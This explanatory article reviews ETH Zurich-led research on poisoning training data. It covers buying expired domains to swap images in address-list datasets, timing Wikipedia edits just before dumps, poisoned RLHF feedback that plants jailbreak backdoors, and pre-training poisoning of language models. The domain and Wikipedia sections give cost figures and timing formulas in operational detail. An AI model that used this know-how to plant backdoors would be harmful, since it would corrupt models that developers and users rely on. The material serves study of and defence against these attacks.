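# Practical poisoning of web-scale and human-feedback training data: the research from ETH Zurich

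## Background: how training data is gathered and what poisoning means

Data poisoning means altering some of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Controlling a few of the developer's data sources can be enough, without breaking into the developer's computers or seeing the model. Developers of large models collect data from sources that almost anyone can write to, such as web pages, Wikipedia articles, and the ratings that paid workers give to a chatbot's answers. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich worked with colleagues at Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere to find out whether an outsider could in practice get harmful examples into that data, what it would cost, and whether the effect would survive later training.

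Developers accept such data because careful collection does not scale. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) notes that labelling ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures sorted into 1,000 classes, cost an estimated several million dollars. Pictures scraped from the web with their accompanying captions cost far less and cover far more kinds of object. Language models also need more text than anyone can check by hand. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) cites scaling estimates under which a model with 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) needs 11 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of training text.

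### The stages of training, and who can reach the data

A language model starts with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token of text that the developer has mostly scraped from the web. This stage is the most open to outsiders. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, post on Reddit or put a billion tokens of arbitrary text on their own website. Pre-training gives the model its general abilities, but the model is still awkward to use because it continues text and does not reliably answer questions.

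Post-training turns the pre-trained model into a helpful and safe assistant. The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. Outsiders have less access to this data than to pre-training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) write that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, which an attacker could conceivably infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less well. According to Zhang and colleagues, an attacker with access to post-training data can do more damage, but companies often verify that data by hand and curate it heavily, whereas pre-training data is so large that it is to some degree unverifiable.

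Training on human preferences follows SFT. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) collects these preferences. An annotator writes a prompt, the model produces two answers, and the annotator marks the better one by some criterion such as harmlessness. Each record therefore holds a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. In the pipeline that Rando and Tramèr followed, the same person writes the prompt and ranks the answers. A dishonest annotator can write any prompt and give any label, but cannot write the answers.

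The developer then trains a reward model on these records. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, and training pushes it towards

r(prompt, chosen answer) > r(prompt, rejected answer)

for every pair. In the last step the chatbot writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the chatbot to raise the score. No annotator labels anything at this point. What a dishonest one did earlier can reach the chatbot only through the reward model and through the prompts, if the developer uses the same prompts again, as Rando and Tramèr assume. For this reason they expected RLHF to be harder to poison than SFT.

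Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly on the preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues applied SFT and then DPO to their models, following the published recipe for Meta's Llama 3 models.

### Poisoning, backdoors and the poisoning rate

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks by what the attacker wants to go wrong. Indiscriminate attacks make a model worse at everything, targeted attacks make it fail on particular inputs, and backdoor attacks give it hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. The trigger is a string of text in a chatbot and usually a small visual pattern in an image model. Backdoors are hard to notice because ordinary tests do not contain the trigger, so the model behaves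 normally in them.

An example from Carlini and Terzis shows how simple the procedure is. They worked with models like CLIP, OpenAI's system for matching images with text, and one of their training sets held 3 million captioned images. Suppose an attacker wants the model to classify every picture that carries a certain patch as a basketball. The attacker pastes a checkerboard square of 16 by 16 pixels into the upper left corner of 300 unrelated pictures and pairs them with captions from the dataset that contain the word "basketball". The developer then trains on the original data plus these 300 pairs. The poisoning rate, meaning the share of the training data that the attacker controls, is 300 in 3 million, or 0.01%. At this rate, the backdoors in the experiments succeeded about half the time, and the poisoned models were not measurably less accurate on clean pictures.

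An attacker needed even less poisoned data to make the model misclassify one particular picture. Adding three copies of the picture with false captions, 0.0001% of the images, gave a 40% chance that the model would assign it the class the attacker chose from the 1,000 in ImageNet. A larger dataset gave little protection, since 15 poisoned images among 15 million still worked 20% of the time.

The captions have to vary because of how these models learn. One network turns images into points in an abstract space, another does the same for text, and training moves each image and its caption closer together. Training on a false pair can move the image towards the caption, as the attacker wants, or the caption towards the image, which doesn't help the attacker. If one image is paired with many different captions, moving the image is the easier adjustment. The attacker also doesn't control what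 later users build on the model, and can only hope that their systems misclassify the misplaced image.

A poisoning rate means little without its unit. The rate is a share of images in image datasets and a share of labelled comparisons in preference data. Zhang and colleagues measure it in tokens. At their usual rate of 0.1%, an attacker could contribute a billion tokens for every trillion in the training set, which is a lot of text to place on the web. Souly and colleagues question whether a percentage is the right measure and count poisoned documents instead.

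### Address lists and snapshots

How an attacker might reach web-scale data depends on how its makers distribute it to the people who train on it. Carlini and colleagues distinguish two methods of distribution.

The maintainer of a distributed dataset publishes only a list of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and users download the content themselves. LAION-5B, a well-known example, lists five billion image addresses with captions, and the images would fill several hundred terabytes. Maintainers publish a list partly to avoid storing that much data, and partly for privacy and copyright reasons, since they usually have no right to distribute other people's photographs. The list and its captions stay as the maintainer wrote them, but the images remain on servers owned by thousands of other people.

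A snapshot dataset, which the papers call a "centralized dataset", is a copy of web content that a curator collects at set times and publishes for everyone to download. Wikipedia releases such copies of its whole text, called dumps, and Common Crawl does the same for a large part of the web. Curators publish snapshots partly to protect the source. Wikipedia forbids automated programs from scraping the live site, and one shared copy spares its servers many separate visits. Because the content keeps changing, curators repeat the collection regularly, often every month.

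The client is the researcher or company that wants the data for training. Clients who start from an address list rarely write their own software to fetch the content and instead rely on a downloader, a tool that a third party maintains. Carlini and colleagues assume that all of these parties are honest. Their attacker has modest skills and little money, and cannot add addresses to the list, remove them, or change captions. The attacker can only alter what some of the listed pages contain, for some period.

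Even such a weak attacker can poison the data, because time passes between the steps of gathering it. A client who downloads a listed picture in 2023 trusts that the address still returns what the maintainer saw in 2021. In split-view poisoning, the attacker changes the content after the maintainer has compiled the list. With a snapshot, every client receives the same copy, so the attacker has to act before it is made. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker makes a malicious edit just before the curator copies the page, so that moderators can't undo it in time.

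### What earlier work took for granted

Research on poisoning is older than web-scale training. Cinà and colleagues trace the first indiscriminate attacks to 2006, against models built for particular computer security tasks. In 2012 researchers first formulated such attacks mathematically in general terms, as two nested optimisation problems. The attacker picks the training data that does the most damage, given that the victim will then fit the best model to it. Targeted and backdoor attacks followed in 2017.

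Much of this literature assumed a powerful attacker. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) cites a survey led by Cinà in which 13 of 16 poisoning papers altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. For a dataset the size of LAION-5B, 10% would be 500 million images. Cinà and colleagues called for more realistic assumptions, including that the attacker controls only a small percentage of the data and knows little about the target.

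Carlini and Terzis met the first of these demands. Comparable attacks on supervised image classifiers had needed to poison about 1% of the training data on average. For CLIP, that would have meant altering roughly a million images, which they considered unrealistic. Their own attacks needed rates a hundred to ten thousand times lower. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) credits their result with laying the ground for later attacks on models that several parties train jointly and on models of graph data. But Carlini and Terzis still assumed, as the field generally did, that the attacker "can inject a small number of examples into the training dataset". They argued that unreviewed data from the web very probably contains at least one adversary's work. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain how an attacker could poison the next big dataset without knowing which pages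 its makers will collect.

Carlini, Terzis and colleagues wrote in 2023 that hundreds of papers presume the attacker can modify the data, then examine how much harm follows, whether the attack can stay hidden, how to defend against it and how to break the defence. They asked whether an attacker could get poisoned data into a training set at all, and suggested that neglect of this question might help explain why they knew of no real poisoning of a web-scale dataset.

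Cinà and colleagues had written that poisoning already happens in practice, but the two statements are compatible. The best-known case in their survey is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations with users and picked up offensive statements from them. Tay's users could add to its training data directly by talking to it, whereas someone who wants to poison a model trained on a published list or a Wikipedia dump has to find a way to get data in through the list or the dump.

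### The ETH Zurich group and its four papers

Florian Tramèr is an assistant professor of computer science at ETH Zurich and leads its Secure and Private AI (SPY) Lab. On his Foresight Institute profile page, *Florian Tramer*, he says he currently studies how large language models behave in the worst case, from an adversary's point of view. Daniel Paleka and Javier Rando are younger researchers at ETH. Paleka worked on the web-scale paper. According to his *CV*, Rando began his doctorate at the ETH AI Center in 2023, with Tramèr as one of his two advisers.

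The main papers, with the dates on which they first appeared, are these:

- February 2023, on address lists and Wikipedia snapshots: Carlini and colleagues. Two of the nine authors, Paleka and Tramèr, were at ETH. The others worked at Google DeepMind, Google, NVIDIA and the security company Robust Intelligence. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy published the paper in 2024.
- November 2023, on human feedback: Rando and Tramèr, both at ETH. They presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2024.
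- October 2024, on poison in pre-training data: Zhang and colleagues, eight authors from Carnegie Mellon University, ETH, Meta and Google DeepMind. Rando, who also gave Meta as an affiliation, shared first authorship with Yiming Zhang, and Tramèr was one of three joint advisers. ICLR published it in 2025.
- October 2025, on the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs: Souly and colleagues, thirteen authors, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Rando is the only one of the four core contributors with an ETH affiliation, which he lists after Anthropic. Tramèr is not an author.

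Only the human-feedback paper comes from ETH alone. Nicholas Carlini, first at Google DeepMind and later at Anthropic, co-wrote three of the four papers, and Tramèr and Rando each co-wrote three as well. Zhang et al. and Souly et al. inserted poison into their own copies of training data, and both cite the 2023 web-scale paper for the premise that a real attacker could reach such data.

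## Buying expired domains to change image datasets

Website owners rent their domain names, usually by the year. When an owner stops paying, the name expires, and after a while anyone can register it. The new owner then controls every web address under that name, including the addresses of pictures that disappeared with the old site. Split-view poisoning exploits this to attack image datasets whose maintainers publish only a list of addresses.

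### From a lapsed domain to a false training pair

The dataset is published as an index of pairs (url_i, c_i), where url_i is the address of the i-th picture and c_i is its caption or label. The maintainer visits url_i, receives a picture x_i and records url_i and c_i in the index, which does not change after publication. If the domain in url_i later lapses, an attacker can register it and place any file at the address. A client who then downloads the dataset receives the attacker's picture x_i′, and the download software gives it the old caption because captions come from the index, not the website. The client's model trains on (x_i′, c_i), a pair the maintainer never saw.

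The attacker can't add addresses or rewrite captions, but can partly work around this because the index is public. Before buying a domain, the attacker can check which images it used to host and read their captions. Someone who wants a model to mistake a certain photograph for an apple can look for image addresses on expired domains with captions that already mention apples, buy those domains, and serve the photograph at all of those addresses.

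The documentation of *LAION-5B* (2022) presented the same property as a safeguard. It advised people who found sensitive pictures of themselves in the index to ask the hosting website to delete them. A deleted picture would then drop out of the dataset automatically, since the dataset held only its address. However, this also means that whoever runs the server decides what the dataset contains, including the next owner of the domain.

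Buying an expired domain lets an attacker change images in a dataset that its maintainer may have finished years ago, but this affects only people who download the images afterwards. To find out whether the attack was practical, Carlini and colleagues therefore had to measure how much of each dataset was hosted on domains that were for sale, and whether people were still downloading it.

### What a small budget buys

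The researchers examined ten image datasets released between 2010 and 2022. They counted a domain as expired if four attempts to look it up in the internet's directory of names, made in May and August 2022, all failed. Repeating the lookup months apart made it unlikely that a site with a temporary fault was counted as expired. They counted an expired domain as buyable only if a registrar, a company that sells domain names, explicitly listed it as for sale in August 2022. They left out names held by squatters, who register domains to resell them, because buying from a squatter is often slow and expensive.

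An attacker with limited money would first buy the domains that had hosted the most listed images per dollar. The researchers ranked the domains this way, using prices from Google Domains. Working down the ranking until the money runs out gives the largest share of a dataset that a budget can buy, or close to it. The table shows the results for four of the ten datasets at a budget of $10,000, together with the download counts discussed below. LAION-400M is a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B. COYO-700M and CC-3M are also collections of captioned web pictures, and PubFig contains photographs of public figures' faces.

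| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $10,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.06% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.15% | at least 5 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.11% | at least 29 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.48% | at least 15 |

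Across the ten datasets, the share of images on domains that could be bought ranged from 0.02% in the English-language part of LAION-5B to 0.79% in FaceScrub, another collection of faces. These are lower bounds, partly because the researchers asked for prices only for the 10,000 domains that mattered most in each dataset.

The study's best-known figure is that controlling 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M would have cost no more than $60 a year. That is about 40,800 images in LAION-400M, at roughly 0.15 cents each, or about 74,700 in COYO-700M, at 0.08 cents each. The researchers chose 0.01% because Carlini and Terzis had planted backdoors at that poisoning rate two years earlier.

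The price per image rises steeply after the cheapest images are bought. For $10,000, an attacker could buy at least 245,000 images in LAION-400M, at an average of up to four cents each. That is about six times as many images as $60 buys, for about 167 times the money, although the gap would be smaller if the researchers had priced more domains. The $60 covers only the cheapest images, whatever their captions, so an attacker who needs particular captions should expect to pay more.

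In the small datasets, these percentages amount to few images. In PubFig, 0.01% is six pictures, and buying all the available expired domains would give an attacker control of about 290. Whether altering six pictures would have any effect depends on the model and the attack, and the study did not train any model on the face datasets.

Carlini and colleagues report that older datasets are easier to poison because more of their domains have had time to expire. PubFig, the oldest of the ten datasets, had the largest share of images on expired domains. But the relationship is loose, since COYO-700M, the newest, had a larger share than CC-3M, which was four years older.

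Downloading COYO-700M as soon as it was released would not have avoided the problem. The dataset came out on 30 August 2022, while the researchers were writing their paper, and they measured it the same day. At least 0.15% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for $10,000. Its makers had taken nearly a year to collect the index, long enough for some of the first domains they visited to lapse. Most of the datasets in the study were already a year or more old by then, and the COYO-700M result also helps to answer the objection that everyone who wanted them might have downloaded them before the domains expired.

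### Who would have received the altered images

To find out who still downloaded the datasets, the researchers bought expired domains as an attacker would, but served no images from them. For each dataset, they bought the three expired domains that had hosted the most images and three others at random. For six months from August 2022, a server recorded the time of every request, the full address requested and a scrambled form of the sender's IP address (the number that identifies a connection to the internet). It received about 15 million requests a month, or six per second.

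Many of these requests had nothing to do with machine learning, since search engines and other automated programs also visit old addresses. The researchers counted an IP address as downloading a dataset only if it met two conditions within a given period:

- Recall: it requested at least 90% of the dataset's image addresses that the researchers now owned, including at least one on each of the six domains.
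- Precision: at least half of its requests to the researchers' domains were for images in that dataset.

A general web crawler would normally fail the precision test because it also requests other pages on the same sites, and a casual visitor would fail the recall test because they would not come across images from six unrelated websites that have only a dataset in common. For CC-3M, the server received 51,000 image requests a month from 2,401 IP addresses. Of these addresses, 2,007 passed the precision test, 70 passed the recall test, and 64 passed both. Those 64 sent 28,000 of the 51,000 requests.

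Over the six months, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though the monthly minimums in their table add up to 690 for the ten datasets. The method probably undercounts because it assumes that each client downloads from a single IP address. A company that spreads a download over many machines would fail the recall test at each of them. People who download only part of a dataset also fail it.

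Partial downloads matter most for the largest collections. The English-language part of LAION-5B, with 2.3 billion images, had at least seven full downloads a month, while Conceptual 12M, with 12 million, had at least 33. The researchers found that people rarely download the billion-image lists in full and mainly use them to make smaller ones, such as LAION-Aesthetics. An address that an attacker controls can therefore pass from the large list into a smaller one, and the count of full downloads does not include the people who use the smaller list.

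Two further observations support the claim that these visitors were downloading datasets. Most requested the pictures in exactly the random order in which the indexes list them, some within hours and others over several weeks, and it is hard to think of another reason for doing so. Also, 77% of the traffic carried the identifier of the same version of Firefox, which Mozilla had superseded in February 2020. That identifier is written into the code of img2dataset, a popular free tool for downloading image datasets. The wide use of one tool later made a defence easier to distribute, because a check added to it could reach most clients.

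The log does not record what the visitors did with the pictures. Some may have trained a model that others now use, and some may have been students trying out a script. The 800 downloads measure how many people an attacker could have reached, but nobody knows how many models would have been poisoned.

The researchers did not poison any data. Their server answered every image request with a "404 Not Found" error, which makes download tools skip the image, as they would have if nobody had owned the domain. Each domain's home page explained the study and offered to return the domain to any owner who had let it lapse by accident, but no one wrote. ETH Zurich's ethics board classed the study as exempt from review. Google, which has no such board, had its specialists in ethics, law, privacy and security review the plan.

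### Looking for earlier attacks

Carlini and colleagues thought somebody might already have used the opportunity, since it had existed for years and took little skill. They looked for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now returned different pictures. Registration records show when a domain was last bought. To detect different pictures, they could compare exact fingerprints of the files, but these also change when a picture is harmlessly resized. They could instead measure the pictures' similarity with a model such as CLIP, which tolerates harmless changes, but a careful attacker might be able to evade this check.

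The researchers had the original images for CC-3M, so they could compare images both by appearance and exactly. Among all domains with more than ten images in the dataset, the comparison by appearance flagged one. A squatter had bought it and answered every image request with an advertisement. The exact comparison flagged the same domain and two others. The owners of those two had let their registrations lapse temporarily, and the files had changed because someone had re-encoded them.

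LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had saved the original images, only their CLIP embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each image's content. The researchers compared the embeddings from the dataset's release in November 2021 with those of images they downloaded in April and August 2022. They counted an image as modified if the similarity had fallen below 0.99, where 1 means the embeddings are identical. By August, 183 million images counted as modified, or 45% of the dataset, spread over 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains. No domain matched the pattern of an attack. The researchers also checked a sample of a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most modified images, and found nothing that appeared malicious. In many cases the original owner still held the domain, or it was up for sale.

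For CC-3M, this is fairly good evidence that nobody had carried out a large attack by 2022, since the originals were available and only a few domains needed an explanation. The LAION-400M result is weaker because a thousand poisoned pictures would have been one in every 183,000 modified ones, and a small attack that kept the pictures similar could have gone unnoticed. The search also doesn't cover anything that happened after it ended.

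Domains that have had a previous owner make up close to a fifth of all daily registrations, according to figures from the security company Infoblox reported in TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe*. Infoblox estimates that one buyer, whose domains mostly serve a sports piracy business, has spent more than $7 million on expired names. These purchases don't concern datasets, but they show that strangers regularly take over the kind of addresses that image indexes contain for unrelated reasons, so a change of owner is by itself weak evidence of poisoning.

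### Training a model on altered images

Buying control of images helps an attacker only if the model learns from them as intended. Earlier experiments by Carlini and Terzis didn't fully settle whether it would, because they mostly used a dataset of 3 million images and let the attacker write the captions. Carlini and colleagues repeated the test on LAION-400M, which is more than a hundred times larger, and kept the original captions. They altered only their own copy of the data.

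In the first test, the attacker tried to make the model misclassify a particular picture. The researchers picked ten ImageNet classes whose names each appeared in the captions of at least 1,000 images on cheap domains that were for sale. For each class, they replaced 1,000 of those images with one unrelated picture. If the class was "apple", the model trained on the same unrelated picture 1,000 times, each time with a different old caption that mentioned an apple. The varied captions help the attacker for the same reason as in Carlini and Terzis's experiments.

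They then trained a model with OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, for 32 passes over the whole dataset on 16 high-end graphics processors. Such a model classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of all 1,000 ImageNet classes and returning the closest. For six of the ten pictures, it returned the class the attacker wanted.

The second test targeted the safety filter that came with version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text. The filter measures how close a picture lies to a list of forbidden concepts in CLIP's abstract space and blocks the picture if it is too close. The researchers took ten harmless pictures and used each to replace 1,000 images whose captions the LAION index had flagged as unsafe. After training, the filter blocked about 90% of the harmless pictures. The main text gives the figure as "above 90%" and the appendix as 90%, which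 would be nine of the ten pictures. The researchers did not test whether they could get an unsafe picture past the filter.

A thousand images in 400 million is a poisoning rate of 0.00025% for a single target. (The appendix prints 0.000025%, which has one zero too many.) Training a model of this kind is expensive, so the researchers tested all twenty targets in the same run, and the model saw up to 20,000 altered images, or about 0.005% of the dataset. The attacks used different pictures and probably interfered little with one another, but one run is not enough to prove this.

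Ten targets of each kind are also too few to estimate success rates precisely. Six successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 26% and 88%, and nine out of ten with one between about 56% and nearly 100%. The result is good evidence that the attack can work at this scale without control over the captions, but it gives only a rough idea of how often the attack works and does not show that the safety filter is an easier target than the classifier.

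The attacker's choice of wrong class was also limited, because the class had to be common in captions on cheap domains. For each of the two tests, the domains would have cost at most $1,000 for all ten targets, or about $100 per target. That is up to ten cents per image used, far more than the 0.15 cents for LAION-400M's cheapest images, as expected when the captions have to fit.

Neither test planted a backdoor, so for backdoors the 0.01% figure still rests on the smaller experiments in which the attacker wrote the captions.

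Later work suggests that an attacker may need fewer than 1,000 copies. In *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which poisons CLIP models through captions, attacks on a single picture stopped improving at about 35 poisoned samples. However, that attacker chooses the wording of the captions, and the datasets were much smaller than LAION-400M. An attacker who buys expired domains has to use the existing captions and may well need more samples.

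### Image datasets since 2022

Dataset makers have continued to publish lists of addresses. In April 2023, two months after the split-view attack became public, a group of researchers released DataComp CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), the makers publish a table of addresses, captions and other details, including a fingerprint of each image, along with a script that fetches the images from the web. People had downloaded the DataComp tables 2.2 million times by the time of the audit, including half a million times in October 2024. Far fewer people will have gone on to fetch the images, so this number is not comparable with the 800 downloads of 2022.

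CommonPool also had an earlier gap, because its makers took the addresses and captions from Common Crawl's copies of the web from 2014 to 2022 and only then downloaded the pictures. If a domain had changed hands in between, they would have downloaded the new owner's picture and paired it with the old caption. A fingerprint taken then would match the wrong picture, so checking it later would not reveal the swap. This is an inference from the order of the steps, and there is no evidence that anyone exploited the gap.

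LAION-5B's makers withdrew the dataset in December 2023 after an investigator found links to child sexual abuse material in it. They released a version without the detected links in August 2024.

No count from 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat the measurement of buyable domains. What researchers do report is how many pictures they can still download:

- In 2023, *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) put the share of dead links in LAION-5B at approximately 10%.
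- For *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), researchers could obtain 9.8 million of the 12.8 million pictures in CommonPool's smallest version and 98.3 million of the 128 million in the next one, about 77% in both cases.

Not all of the missing quarter of the dataset is for sale, because downloads also fail when a site has deleted a picture, blocks automated programs or responds too slowly. In 2022, between 0.3% and 6.5% of images were on expired domains, and only some of those domains could be bought.

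A successful download doesn't prove that the picture is the original one, either. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) examines this problem for cited web pages. It found that 11.8% of the cited addresses were dead, judging by the server's status code. The figure rose to 16.0% when the researchers also counted error pages, substitute pages and parked domains that returned the success code. Image datasets may differ, but anyone who counts only successful downloads will make the same kind of mistake.

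People who rebuild a dataset from its addresses know about the broken files. For *Theia* (2026), researchers collected pictures from Incidents1M, a labelled collection that its makers also distribute as addresses. The researchers' software discarded incomplete files and error pages returned in place of images, and tried more addresses until it had the 100,000 intact pictures they needed. These checks catch accidental damage, but they would let through an attacker's picture, which would be a complete and valid image file.

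The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme of the US intelligence community, still lists buying expired dataset domains among the risks to the AI supply chain. It relies on a talk that Will Pearce, who co-wrote the 2023 study, gave that year at the Black Hat security conference.

### Why text needs another route

Buying an expired domain is less useful for attacking a language model. Most large text datasets come from Common Crawl's snapshots, so the attacker's text has to be on the page when the crawler visits. The attacker could put it on a bought domain, but any new website would work too, and text datasets have no trusted old caption to exploit.

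Some people are already trying to get such text into training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) covers tools that produce poisoned text or code for crawlers to collect, including Poison Fountain, which dates from December 2025 and targets language models. In eleven of the online threads that the study analysed, people claimed that Poison Fountain's output gets past the filters that developers apply to training data, while in sixteen, people expected the filters to remove it.

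Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for a method that requires no website at all, which is to post comments on other people's pages. They scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comment sections on 3.4%. In copies of those pages they replaced real comments with poisoned ones and ran the usual processing. The software that extracts plain text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplied together,

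0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

so an attempt on a random page would have a chance of about 0.13% of ending up in the training data. To place 250 documents, the number that Souly and colleagues found sufficient for a backdoor, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated posting.

The real chance is probably lower. The estimate counts every page with a comment section as open to the attacker, although some sites require an account. The formula also leaves out the possibility that moderators delete a comment before the crawler reaches the page.

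## Editing Wikipedia just before its snapshots

Wikipedia's moderators are usually much quicker than crawlers. Volunteers and automated programs watch the changes to articles and revert bad ones, restoring the earlier text. Vandalism often lasts only a few minutes, according to a Wikipedia page that Carlini and colleagues cite.

Vandalism at a random moment will therefore rarely affect a language model. Developers train on Wikipedia's dumps, not on the live site, so a bad edit has to be on the page when Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, copies it for a dump. In 2022 Wikimedia made these dumps twice a month.

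However, a dump does not change once Wikimedia has made it. If the copying program reaches an article a minute before a moderator reverts the vandalism, the dump keeps the bad text. Frontrunning poisoning exploits this, and the attacker only needs to know when the program will reach the article. The next dump will contain the repaired article, but anyone who trains on the affected dump, even years later, gets the bad text.

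Many people train on these dumps. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, an influential language model that Google released in 2018, and 1.5% of the Pile, a large open collection of text for training language models. BERT's makers advised anyone reproducing their results to download the latest dump. Zhang and colleagues say that Wikipedia is in virtually all pre-training data and that developers often give it extra weight.

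### Predicting when an article will be copied

Dumps of the English Wikipedia started on the 1st and 20th of each month. Wikimedia's software sorted all articles by ID number, divided the list into blocks and assigned each block to a separate worker, a program that copied its articles one after another. The workers ran in parallel and took nearly a day to finish. One article might be copied within minutes of the start and another twenty hours later, so an attacker who knew only the starting time could mistime an edit by most of a day.

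Carlini and colleagues found two regularities that narrow this down. Wikimedia published live statistics on dumps in progress, so anyone could see when one had started, and the workers kept nearly the same pace from one dump to the next. If a worker reached an article eight hours into the previous dump, it would reach it about eight hours into the current one:

t_i ≈ t_0 + (t_i,prev − t_0,prev)

Here t_i is when the worker copies article i, t_0 is when the current dump starts, and "prev" marks the same two times for the previous dump.

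The dumps don't record t_i,prev, but the attacker can estimate it from Wikipedia's public log, which gives the exact time of every edit. The worker copied the article after the last edit that appears in the previous dump and before the first edit that doesn't. For a single article this gap is wide, often several days, because most articles are edited infrequently.

Other articles in the same block help to close the gap, because the worker always goes through them in order of ID. Suppose an article earlier in the block received an edit that is in the dump. The worker had not yet copied that article when the edit was made, so it cannot have reached article i either. In the same way, if an article later in the block received an edit that is missing from the dump, the worker had already passed article i by then. The researchers therefore took these two limits:

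- t_i,low is the time of the latest edit that is in the dump, among article i and all articles before it in the block.
- t_i,high is the time of the earliest edit that is missing from the dump, among article i and all articles after it in the block.

Each article's true copying time lies within an interval. If a worker copies articles at a steady pace, their copying times should fall on a straight line, so the researchers fitted a line through the intervals of all the articles in a block and used it to estimate when each article was copied.

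In an example with invented times, the previous dump started at 02:00. The target article was last edited three days before the dump and next edited two days after, so its own edit history barely narrows down when it was copied. But an article slightly earlier in the block received an edit at 09:40 that is in the dump, and one slightly later received an edit at 10:20 that is not. The worker must have copied the target article between those times. The fitted line gives an estimate of 10:00, eight hours after the start. If the next dump starts at 03:30, the attacker should expect the worker to reach the article at about 11:30.

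The researchers' measurements are less precise than their claim that an attacker can predict the copying time of any article "down to the minute". For the previous dump, the line's estimates were on average 27 minutes from the farther end of the interval, so the average error was at most 27 minutes. Carrying the estimate forward to the next dump added up to about 30 minutes of error in most cases. The researchers therefore assumed that an attacker could come within an hour of the true time on average.

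Dumps became slightly faster over time, so workers tended to arrive earlier than predicted. An attacker who edited exactly at the predicted time would often be too late.

### How long bad edits last

An attacker who can time an edit only to within an hour of the snapshot needs it to survive for about that long. The researchers studied how long bad edits last using all changes to the English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022, because they considered the more direct test, vandalising articles and waiting, unethical. They identified reversions by words that editors commonly use in their comments, such as "rv", and assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it. They took the time between the two edits as the lifetime of the bad one.

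Their paper gives these points on the resulting curve for the English Wikipedia:

| Time after the edit | Share of reversions that had happened |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50% |
| 30 minutes | about 65% |
| 1 hour | about 68% |
| 1 day | 90% |

Half of all reversions happen almost immediately, but the rest can take a long time. The share of reversions made within an hour of the edit is only three percentage points higher than the share made within half an hour. An attacker who could predict copying times to within 30 minutes would therefore do little better than one who could predict them to within an hour. A big improvement would require predicting them to within a few minutes.

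The method probably understates how long vandalism lasts. When an innocent edit followed the vandalism before somebody reverted both, the researchers counted only the time since the innocent edit. They also couldn't count bad edits that nobody noticed. But their word list matches every kind of reversion, including those in disputes between sincere editors, and these may take longer than reverting obvious vandalism.

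How long an edit lasts will also depend on its content, but the study uses one curve for all edits. A paragraph of nonsense containing a backdoor trigger would probably disappear faster than the average reverted edit, while a plausible false date might last for months.

### The 6.5% estimate

The attack fails if the worker copies the article before the edit, or if a moderator reverts the edit before the worker arrives. The attacker therefore shifts all edits by an amount of time, a, relative to the predictions. A negative a means editing earlier than predicted, which lowers the risk of being late but raises the risk that a moderator reverts the edit in time.

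For a given a, Carlini and colleagues estimated the share of articles that the attacker would poison as

A(a) = average over all articles i of (1 − p_i) × m_i

where p_i is the probability that a moderator reverts the edit before the worker copies the article, and m_i is 1 if the attacker makes the edit in time and 0 otherwise. They tried a range of values for a and kept the one with the highest result.

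The researchers didn't know exactly when each article was copied, so they used whichever end of the interval was worse for the attacker. An edit counted only if it was made before t_i,low, the earliest moment the worker could have copied the article, and survived until t_i,high, the latest such moment.

In the invented example, suppose the attacker chooses an a of minus 45 minutes and edits the article at 10:45. The edit log later shows that the worker copied the article between 10:50 and 11:30. The edit came before 10:50, so m_i is 1. The edit has to survive the 45 minutes until 11:30, and about a third of reverted edits last that long, so the article adds about 0.33 to the sum. If the attacker had waited until 10:55, the article would have added nothing, even though the worker may not have copied it until 11:15.

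The highest value of A(a) for the English Wikipedia was 0.065, so under these assumptions an attacker who edited every article once could have poisoned at least 6.5% of them.

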